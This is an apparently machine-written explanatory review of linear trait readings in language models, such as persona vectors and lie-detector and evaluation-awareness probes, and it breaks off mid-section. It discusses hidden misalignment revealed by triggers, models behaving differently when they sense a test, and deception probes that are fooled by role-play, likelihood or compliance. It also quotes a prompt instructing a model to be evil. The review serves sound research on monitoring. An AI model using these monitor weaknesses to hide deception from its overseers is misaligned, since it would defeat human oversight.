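# How far linear readings of a language model's traits can be trusted

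## How is a trait read from a language model's activations?

A linear reading of a trait is a number that researchers compute from a language model's internal state and treat as the amount of a character trait, such as malice, dishonesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), present in the model at that moment. Researchers can also ask a model whether it is malicious or watch what it does on test prompts, but it may answer falsely, or behave well on the tests and badly elsewhere. Measuring the internal state might avoid both problems. Researchers use such readings to monitor training, to filter training data, and to argue over whether training has removed a model's bad traits or only hidden them. For that last purpose, the readings have to be right about things that nobody can check from the outputs, so it matters how researchers compute them.

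### Activations and directions

A language model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer adds its result to the list it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so the residual stream is a natural place to look for a trait.

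A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Early evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems assigned to words. Subtracting "queen" from "king", for example, gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of the idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and separates two versions of it. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a direction. This is false, since some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is that some features are directions. It has many supporting examples, but no result could refute it, because it allows for features that are not directions.

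Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of this kind should name one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. Their best illustration is a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used weighted sums of the network's activations to predict whether each square held a black or a white piece, and got 62 to 75% right. When they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, they got 99% right. Only the definition of the feature had changed. The claim that "sycophancy is a direction" is likewise too vague to test until someone specifies what counts as sycophancy, on which prompts, and in which model and layer.

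### The extraction recipe

Chen, Arditi and colleagues published the standard method for reading traits in 2025 under the name "persona vectors", and others have followed it closely. A *persona vector*, also called a *trait direction*, is a vector in activation space that represents a trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) used the original pipeline unchanged as late as November 2026. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), which studies how a model's personality affects its answers to school questions and its grading, explains the steps clearly.

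Researchers begin by writing opposed pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation. One side of each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to show the opposite, with five wordings for each side. For "evil", a typical instruction reads "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering." The model then answers the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. A common question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, which leaves room for a good or a wicked answer without mentioning either. The two collections of answers form the contrast set.

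Both sides use the same questions, so the effect of topics such as wallets and neighbours on the activations should roughly cancel when one side is subtracted from the other. Any difference besides the trait, such as tone or the wording of the instruction, is a confound. It will not cancel, so it ends up in the direction along with the trait.

Next, a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100, both for the trait and for coherence. Wu and Henriksson keep an answer only if it reaches 50 on each. The cut-offs vary. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a version that keeps answers that score 50 or more on the trait side and 50 or less on the other, and discards refusals. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on 240 traits and kept a trait only if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more. Without such a filter, the average would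 mix evil answers with answers in which the model ignored the instruction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found the filter indispensable for half-trained models, which often write nonsense. But the filter can also leave nothing to average. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) told the open model gpt-oss-20b to be evil, and it refused every time, so the trait side of the contrast set stayed empty.

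The researchers then run each surviving answer through the model, record the activation at every token of the answer, and average over the tokens. That gives one vector per answer and layer. Averaging again over all answers on a side gives two means, and the trait direction is their difference:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad d = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the mean activation with the trait, $\bar{h}^{-}$ the mean without it, and $d$ the same direction scaled to length one.

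Each layer yields its own direction, so researchers have to choose a layer. Wu and Henriksson use one about halfway through the model for all traits. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, try several and pick one where adding the direction strongly changes the model's text but leaves it coherent. This is a reasonable way to find a layer where the direction affects the text, but that layer may not be the one where a measurement is most accurate.

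Nghiem and colleagues record the activation at the last token of the input instead of averaging over answers. The model has not written anything at that point, so they don't need a judge. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of ready-made sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, instead of instructions. Two papers can therefore both report a direction for the same trait even though one recorded a model writing in character and the other recorded a model that had just been told to do so.

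### The reading and the cosine

To read a trait from a new activation $h$, one projects it onto the direction:

$$s = h \cdot d$$

Suppose activations had only two entries. The mean with the trait is (3, 1) and the mean without it is (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The reading for a new state (2.5, 4) is then 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5. This number is hard to interpret without the readings for the two means, which are 3 with the trait and 1 without it. The new reading is three quarters of the way from 1 to 3, which one might call fairly strong. But it ignores the second entry, which is 4 in the new state and 1 in both means. The new state may be quite unlike anything in the contrast set, and the reading would not show it.

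Because the zero point is arbitrary, researchers who study training usually report how much a reading changed. Nghiem and colleagues average the activations over 115 neutral prompts, project the average onto directions extracted before training, and subtract the untrained model's reading. To compare models, they also divide by the typical length of an activation, which varied about eightyfold between the models they tested.

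Comparing two traits calls for the cosine of the angle between their directions:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If a second trait has means (4, 5) and (1, 1), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. The cosine between this difference and the first direction is 3/5, or 0.6.

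Whether a cosine of 0.6 is large depends on the number of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of seven to nine billion parameters, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, while a cosine near zero is what we would expect from two arbitrary directions. The cosine also depends on the units of each axis. If we halve the scale of the second axis in the example, (3, 4) becomes (3, 2), and the cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.83 though the traits haven't changed. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a cosine requires a definition of angle, while a difference of means does not. Cosines can still be useful, but anyone who argues from one assumes that the model's raw coordinates are the right ones for measuring angles.

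### Reading, probing, steering and ablating

Like a reading, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, but it learns the weights from labelled examples to predict the label as well as possible. These weights need not match the difference of means. Yao and colleagues show that the two are different kinds of object. If we halve the second entry of every activation, the second entry of the mean difference also halves, but the probe's second weight must double for the probe to give the same answers. Treating one as the other therefore requires a further assumption about geometry.

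A successful reading or probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover information about the trait, but not that the model uses that information. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use, and only an intervention can support a claim about use.

Steering is one such intervention. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and checks whether the text changes. If adding the "evil" direction makes answers crueller, then adding it is enough to produce cruelty, but cruelty that occurs without steering may have a different cause. A careful experiment also tests random directions of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the model.

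Ablation removes the component along a direction: $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. In the example, it turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). If the trait then disappears from the model's behaviour, the model was relying on something along that line. If the trait stays, the model either never used the direction or can produce the same behaviour another way. Ablation is also crude because it sets the reading to 0, while the mean without the trait was 1. The ablated state therefore lies further out than an ordinary trait-free one.

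### Identity training

A language model can play many personas, and by default it plays a helpful assistant. Identity training, also known as character training, is meant to shape what that assistant is like. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, contrasts it with prompting, which is easy but unstable, and with steering, which doesn't change the weights. Character training changes the weights so that the model keeps the same traits, values and manner in every conversation. Anthropic introduced a character training stage with Claude 3. Most companies disclose little about their methods.

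In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version of character training. They write a constitution of about ten first-person statements describing traits, such as a willingness to joke about one's own mistakes. A stronger model answers prompts using the constitution, and the model being trained answers without it. A preference-learning method then makes that model more likely to answer like the stronger one and less likely to answer as it did before. Finally, the model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them.

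Afterwards, when given a choice between two traits, the models were more likely to adopt the intended traits and less likely to adopt opposing ones. Three different models also became more alike, as the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Anthropic likewise reports on its Alignment Science Blog that teaching principles and detailed descriptions of Claude's character can work better than demonstrations of good behavior alone.

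Some evidence suggests that training aimed at identity also affects misalignment. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick out their own summaries from pairs. On a version of GPT-4.1 with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples), this cut the average misalignment score from 0.49 to under 0.1. Training on correct financial advice or general-knowledge questions did the same. But when the training came before the bad examples, only the identity task improved all four of their measures on that model. These results concern behaviour and don't show what happened to the traits inside the model.

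### Four hypotheses and three inferences

The training may have removed the misaligned traits, or left them separate, each tied to its own circumstances. It may instead have merged them, so that traits such as malice and deceit now have one internal cause that is active across many contexts. We call this integrated misalignment. The traits may also be hidden, meaning that they are present but ordinary tests don't detect them, and in that case they could be either merged or separate.

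There is some evidence for each of these possibilities. The suppression of opposing traits in Maiya and colleagues' models is what removal would look like from outside. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) supports separateness by describing an Anthropic study in which standard alignment training made a misaligned model safe in chat, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only conversing. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 model organisms, which are models with deliberately implanted flaws, to give similar outputs across related inputs. Cheating on tasks and emergent misalignment generally went down but sycophancy went up, which is hard to explain if all three have a single cause. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports hiding, reporting that after several common remedies, contextual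 triggers could still bring out the misbehaviour.

Researchers have four measurements with which to choose between the hypotheses, and a simple version of each hypothesis makes the following predictions.

| Hypothesis | Readings after training | Cosines between trait directions | Dimensions the traits span | Ablating one trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Low in every context | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Little left to change |
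| Merged | Rise and fall together | High | Few | Weakens the others |
| Left separate | Differ by trait and context | Low | Many | Leaves the others alone |
| Hidden | Low until a trigger appears, or low throughout | Depends on what is hidden | Depends on what is hidden | Depends on what is hidden |

As the table shows, a low reading can't distinguish a removed trait from a hidden one, because both can give identical readings. Concluding from a low reading that a trait is gone is an absence claim. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait directions from the model OLMo-3 at many points in its initial training. Directions from the first fraction of a percent of that training still steered the finished assistant, even after every later stage meant to make it well behaved. They conclude that the later stages only adjust how strongly the persona is expressed. If so, an absence claim can be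 at most that the trait no longer operates by default, because the model still has the means to express it. A fall in the reading also needs to be compared with the effect of harmless training, because Nghiem and colleagues saw substantial movement along trait directions after that too.

The integration claim is that traits share one cause, inferred from the similarity of their directions. Researchers measure this similarity with cosines and by counting dimensions, usually through principal component analysis, which finds the few axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Lu and colleagues found that four to seven axes captured 70% of the variation among their 240 trait directions. But these were ordinary released models, and the traits included calm, flippancy and a taste for metaphor, so the result is not strong support for integration. Traits ordinarily overlap. *Activation-Space Personality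 Steering* (2025), for example, reports a cosine of −0.554 between agreeableness and neuroticism, about what a psychologist might expect. To support the integration claim, the similarity would have to exceed what the same model showed before training. Even then, two traits might have similar directions because people describe them in similar words.

The separation claim is that two traits are independent because their directions are dissimilar. Low cosines are weak evidence for this because arbitrary directions also have low cosines. Two directions with a low cosine can even belong to the same trait. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' model, the earliest usable direction for a trait had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final direction for that trait, but it still steered successfully.

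Ablation is a better test of whether directions act independently than the angles between them. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied one group of directions that changed how much risk a model said it would take, and a second, nearly perpendicular group that changed how much it took in gambling games. They removed one group's components from the other's steering vectors, and separately from the model's activations at every layer and token, in case the two groups interacted later in the computation. The steering effects kept 92 to 102% of their strength. Within each group, though, they found directions that depended on one another as the model ran, so a researcher who compared only the angles between vectors at the point where they are added could have mistaken connected causes for separate ones.

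## Does the contrast set capture the trait or something that came with it?

A trait direction contains every confound in its contrast set at full strength. Collecting more answers does not weaken these confounds, because averaging cancels only random variation between answers.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a formality pair in which one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other asks for a text to a friend about the quarter. The answers will differ in formality, but also in medium, audience and probably length. The persona-vector recipe controls for more by asking the model the same questions on both sides. But one side also instructs the model to be evil, and a model trained as a helpful assistant has to play a part to follow that instruction. The resulting direction may contain role-play, or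 obedience to a strange order, along with malice. Directions for sycophancy and dishonesty extracted in the same way could also contain role-play or obedience.

### The arithmetic of a confound

Suppose that the trait shifts the activation by a vector $t$ of length one, and that a confound shifts it by $c$ along a perpendicular direction $u$, also of length one. The extracted direction is then

$$v = t + c\,u,$$

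with length √(1 + c²). An answer with the trait but without the confound raises the reading by 1/√(1 + c²). An answer with the confound but without the trait raises it by c²/√(1 + c²). At c = 2 these come to 0.45 and 1.79, so the harmless answer gets a reading four times as high. This is a problem for absence claims. If training removes only the confound, say by making the model less willing to play characters, the reading drops from 2.24 to 0.45 while the trait stays exactly as strong as it was.

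Cosines go wrong as well. Take two unrelated traits, with perpendicular directions $t_1$ and $t_2$, whose contrast sets share one confound:

$$\cos(t_1 + cu,\; t_2 + cu) = \frac{c^2}{1 + c^2}$$

The dot product is c² because only the confound appears in both vectors. Now take a single trait and extract it twice, from contrast sets with two unrelated confounds. This time only the trait appears in both vectors, so the dot product is 1:

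$$\cos(t + cu_1,\; t + cu_2) = \frac{1}{1 + c^2}$$

| Size of confound, c | Two unrelated traits, same confound | One trait, two different confounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A shared confound can therefore make separate traits look integrated, and different confounds can make a single trait look like two. A cosine of 0.5 could come from either case. A shared confound can even make traits that point partly away from each other look alike. It changes their true cosine r to (r + c²)/(1 + c²), so a confound twice as large as the trait (c = 2) turns −0.5 into 0.7.

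These formulas assume that the shifts add up and are perpendicular, which will be only roughly true of real activations. But confounds of size 1 to 2 seem realistic. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound by extracting directions for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from a single topic. The cosine between the extracted direction and the topic's direction reached 0.849, which corresponds to a c of about 1.6. Two unrelated concepts with the same skew would have a cosine of about 0.72 with each other.

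Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found confounds of similar size without planting any, while studying evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. Researchers usually extract this direction by subtracting the mean activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from the mean on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text with every pair. Two directions computed from the same pair on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, although they were supposed to represent the same concept. If we count the wording as the confound, c is about 1.3. More tasks would not have helped, because a single task already gave almost the same direction as the full set.

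The wording also determined whether the probe's score rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framings, and two published studies that disagree about its sign both fall within that range. Comparing one model before and after identity training is also a comparison between models, so the direction of the change might depend on the prompts too. Noël tested only four models and compared sizes rather than stages of training, but anyone who reports that a reading fell should show that it fell under several wordings.

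Directions for different traits can look similar because they share a confound, such as the speaker's voice. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) used recordings of ten speakers to extract directions for anger, happiness, surprise and sadness from Moshi, a model that listens and talks at the same time. Roughly a third of the similarity between two emotion directions came from the speakers' voices. When Kuli built the directions from different speakers, the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60, and the cosine between two anger directions was only 0.65. A linear probe on the same activations still separated anger from surprise with about 90% accuracy, so the activations do distinguish the two emotions despite the similar cosines.

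Researchers often attribute a high cosine to something more interesting than a confound. *PERSONA* (2026) reports +0.751 between calm and dependable and +0.635 between outgoing and careless, and attributes both to stereotypes in the training text. This is plausible for the first pair, since writers do tend to describe calm people as steady. But two unrelated traits would also have a cosine of about 0.75 if their contrast sets shared a confound 1.7 times as large as the trait difference, and we can't tell from the cosine alone which explanation is right.

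### Lie detectors and role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of what such directions contain. It tests whether linear probes for lying still work when a model plays a character who is wrong about the world. Five of the 15 characters came from real life, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a British wizard, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. Each character got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The system prompt described the character but never told the model what to believe or how to answer.

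Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues kept a question only if all three models were right as the assistant and clearly wrong in character, and the first author checked each one by hand. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it. This definition fits the question of whether a probe tracks the assistant's knowledge or the character's. It also covers any answer that would misinform a user, such as a flat-earther's, though some philosophers would not call a sincerely believed answer a lie.

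They then ran eight earlier probes, one in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that produced it. These scores prove little, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. Noël found a similar weakness in the items used to score evaluation awareness, where word counts alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions with randomly flipped signs, which should carry no information about testing, reached 70% to 116% of the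 published scores.

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed the true answer and the false answer after the same character prompt, and several probes performed much worse. To find out why, they built three more sets of examples in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it.

The first set reverses likelihood. Models normally assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones, and in the role-play data the honest answer was more likely in 83% of pairs. The reversed set uses a quiz game that awards points for wrong answers, and after about 15 rounds a wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation. The second set reverses the character's belief. For example, one prompt describes Nora as privately believing that 7 times 6 is 13 and includes a statement that her reply may or may not match this belief. The third set reverses compliance with instructions.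 The prompt requires an answer in square brackets, but the correct sum is in round brackets and a wrong sum is in square brackets.

These are the scores on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
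| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction before a fact, classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction before a fact, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
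| True and false answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", no minus yes | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes minus no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the compliance column, all the earlier probes score below chance except the one trained on "Are you being deceptive?". That probe scores 0.956, but this doesn't count in its favor because it ranks answers backwards on the ordinary role-play data. A probe that scores 0.032 almost always rates the obedient falsehood as more honest than the disobedient truth. The same thing can happen under a shared character prompt, where the false answer is both more likely and more obedient. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether the probes fail there merely because the model would not have written the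 true answer itself. They placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead, where the model would also not have written one of the two. The average score still rose from 0.676 to 0.798, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

The new probe uses the same kind of simple facts as the older ones, but in some examples the system prompt orders the model always to answer "No" where the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse. The training data contain both answers, labelled by whether they are correct. In these examples the obedient and likely answer is wrong, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a shortcut. This change alone raised the score under compliance reversal from 0.105 to 1.000, and the score under the shared character prompt from 0.885 to 0.975.

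The new probe was designed around the confounds, so its perfect scores on the confounder sets are expected. The role-play scores are better evidence, though the shared character prompt also puts truth in conflict with likelihood and compliance, so it isn't a fully independent test. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on both Gemma models, but it scored only 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. None of the three named confounds explains that gap, so there are probably more to find.

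Absence claims are at risk here because several of these probes would classify a model as honest while it told lies that its role required. Identity training changes which role the model plays by default, which answers it assigns high probability and which instructions it follows. Any of these changes could shift an honesty reading without changing how honest the model is.

### Intent or instruction?

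Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, interpret probes that depend heavily on their prompts more favourably. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. In the training examples, the model's answer is a simple fact, such as a statement about the blue whale, worded the same way whether the prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive. They discarded the last five tokens, so that the probe's input comes mostly from the part of the sentence before it becomes clear whether it is true. They varied the prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, and measured how much each contributed to the differences in performance.

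The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probes therefore capture the intent to deceive. The facts barely matter because they change only the content, while a prompt about white lies calls up a different intention from one about concealment.

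They have some evidence for this beyond the variance. They wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception and tested the resulting probes on artificial examples of each kind. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds gave readings that correlated at around 0.85. Probes for harmless behaviour such as joking formed a separate group, so the probes do more than detect that a prompt is unusual.

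But besides intent, a prompt about deception changes the words the model has just read and what counts as obedience. The artificial examples don't separate these, since Natarajan and colleagues produced them by telling the model to deceive, though with different wording from the training prompts. The finding that prompts matter most is just as likely if the direction mainly records the wording, as in Noël's experiment.

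Two of their observations favour the explanation that the probe picked up something that came with deception. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role where lying would be proper. This is close to what von Klinski and colleagues call compliance, and when they tested a probe built in nearly the same way, it scored 0.170 with compliance reversed. The name "deceptive intent" probably overstates what this direction captures. More specific prompts may well do better, since the probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified the Boeing answer correctly.

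The disagreement matters for integration because, if the correlated probes all detect an intent to deceive, then evasion, exaggeration and forgery have something like a common internal cause. But the probes may instead be detecting the instruction to mislead, in which case the correlation comes from the method and would appear even in a model whose forms of deception were independent. An example in which the model deceives for its own reasons, without being told to, would distinguish the two explanations, and instruction pairs can't provide one.

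### One trait in three kinds of text

Evil has the opposite problem, in that different contrast sets for it give directions that look like different traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" direction from OLMo-3 in three ways. They gave the model a description of a malicious man called Alex and asked what Alex would do, or had it continue a conversation in which Alex speaks, or had it continue a story. In both OLMo-3 and a second model, Apertus-8B, the cosine similarity between any two of the three directions was below 0.5.

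All three directions made OLMo-3 more evil, with average gains of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, although a researcher who saw their low cosines without the labels might well call them three traits. A direction from one kind of text usually worked on the others. Of the nine combinations, only the dialogue direction applied to stories gave a gain that was not statistically significant. The judge model did not cause the low cosines. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced it with another, each direction kept a cosine of at least 0.93 with its earlier version.

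By the formula above, a confound from the kind of text would need a size of just over 1 to bring the cosine this low. Alternatively, the three kinds of text may bring out different sorts of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the steered answers by motive and found more wounded pride with the description direction, and more harm in the name of ideals but very little sadism with the dialogue direction. So the directions seem to differ partly in the sort of evil they capture, and it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from format.

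A low cosine between the directions for malice and deceit does not show that the traits are separate if malice extracted from stories has an equally low cosine with malice extracted from dialogue. The natural baseline is the cosine between directions for the same trait extracted from different contrast sets, but few studies report it.

### What a better contrast set can control

The simplest remedy is to keep the text identical and change only the prompt before it. This rules out differences in the answer's tone, length and topic, but the prompts still differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, and concludes that its probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël's task texts were identical to the byte, but the direction still depended mostly on the framing. Another option is to put different answers after the same prompt.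 The probe in the table trained on such data held up best of the earlier ones under a shared character prompt. But in its training data the honest answer repeats what the prompt says and the dishonest one contradicts it, which may be why it did so badly once complying with the prompt no longer meant telling the truth.

Reversing the confound is stronger. Suppose that we collect four groups of answers, with and without the trait and with and without the confound, and give the groups equal weight. The confound then appears equally often on both sides and cancels:

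$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(t + cu) + t\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[cu + 0\big] = t$$

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied a prompt's format separately from whether it was a test. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions against casual chats, classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten as benchmark questions. Training on all four combinations of purpose (test or ordinary request) and format (benchmark or chat) reduced this error to 7.2%. However, the conversational "tests" all came from a single dialogue dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

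For malice, the missing groups would be cruel answers after an instruction to be kind and kind answers after an instruction to be cruel. Researchers can insert such answers by hand, as von Klinski and colleagues did, but they are then studying text that the model would not have produced. Each confound also doubles the number of groups, so three confounds require 16. The method cancels only the confounds that researchers have thought of.

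Researchers can partly address unknown confounds by averaging over many different contrast sets. If n sets have unrelated confounds of size c, the confound in their average shrinks to c/√n. With c = 2, the cosine between two directions for the same trait rises from 0.2 to about 0.69 when each direction is an average over nine sets. Noël likewise estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine framings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

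There is some evidence that this works. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, averaged activations over questions for each of 15 honest and deceptive roles and 10 sycophantic and blunt ones, and found the main axes along which the roles differ. Probes restricted to three such axes usually transferred better between datasets than probes on the raw activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that the activations often contain a useful signal that a probe could find. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading, and 0.929 when restricted to about 15 well-chosen components of the same activations, though choosing them required labelled examples from the new task. The components the original probe relied on most were not the ones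 that transferred.

However, averaging does not remove a confound that all the sets share. If every contrast set for every trait tells the model to misbehave, the effect of that instruction stays at full strength in all the averages. Averaging can therefore help when traits look more separate than they are, but not when a shared confound makes them look more integrated than they are. Mahadik and Skapars found that a single set of axes for deception and sycophancy together also improved transfer. This might suggest a common cause, but they leave open whether the groupings they see are artefacts of how they built the axes.

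The last remedy is to subtract the confound's direction. In the work of Xenos and colleagues, the steering score had dropped from 0.565 to 0.306, and it recovered to 0.583 when they removed the topic direction they had planted. It helps to know exactly what to remove. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a direction meant to produce analogies made the model repeat the word "Imagine" endlessly at high strength, and removing the directions of the offending words stopped the repetition. This shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%, so the paper concludes that the direction was mostly about meaning. But the change in length understates how much was removed, because removing a component that has a cosine of 0.31 with the vector shortens it by just 5%.

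When researchers don't know which confound to remove, they remove whatever varies most in neutral text. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) deletes enough principal components to cover half of that variation, as an earlier study did. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) notes that this may also discard information about the emotions themselves. The method may also miss the confounds that matter most for misaligned traits, since neutral text contains little role-play and few orders to misbehave.

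Subtracting what several traits have in common is riskier still. Kuli removed the main direction shared by the four emotions, and the cosine between anger and happiness went from +0.69 to −0.56. Much of that change is built into the procedure, because vectors that have lost their common part must point away from one another on average. Steering towards anger worked better with half of the shared part removed and almost stopped working with all of it removed. Xenos and colleagues propose suppressing directions along which the other concepts vary. Their method kept 88% or more of the steering performance without any topic labels (0.543 after the skew). If the other concepts were also misaligned traits, though, it could suppress the cause that an integration claim is about.

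Harmless traits make a better reference. If a researcher extracts pedantry or cheerfulness with the same kind of prompts, whatever these traits share with malice and deceit can't be a misaligned drive, so the researcher can reasonably subtract it or at least measure it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a related comparison with writing style and finds an overlap of 0.182, which is small but far above chance. Whatever malice and deceit still share after that correction would be worth explaining, provided the harmless traits required the model to depart just as far from its usual character.

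## Does a reading keep its meaning when the persona or conversation changes?

Even a contrast set without confounds yields a direction for one setting, usually the default assistant answering a single question. Researchers then apply that direction to long conversations, role-play and retrained models. Suppose that in a new context the trait shifts the activation by a vector $t'$, and that the context itself shifts it by $b$ whether or not the trait is present. On the old direction $d$, the reading then changes by

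$$b \cdot d \;\text{ without the trait,} \qquad b \cdot d + t' \cdot d \;\text{ with it.}$$

The offset, $b \cdot d$, raises or lowers every reading by the same amount, so a threshold set on the default assistant will be wrong, but the trait still changes the reading. The sensitivity, $t' \cdot d$, is the length of $t'$ times the cosine between $t'$ and $d$. When the trait appears, the reading rises by 40% of the length of the trait's shift if the cosine is 0.4, stays the same if it is 0, and falls if it is negative.

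### A factuality direction that reverses

The clearest reversals concern factuality, where researchers can check the right answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, wrote yes-or-no questions and gave Gemma 3 27B each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A linear probe learned to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the answer token. To summarise how well it did, they computed a margin score:

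$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

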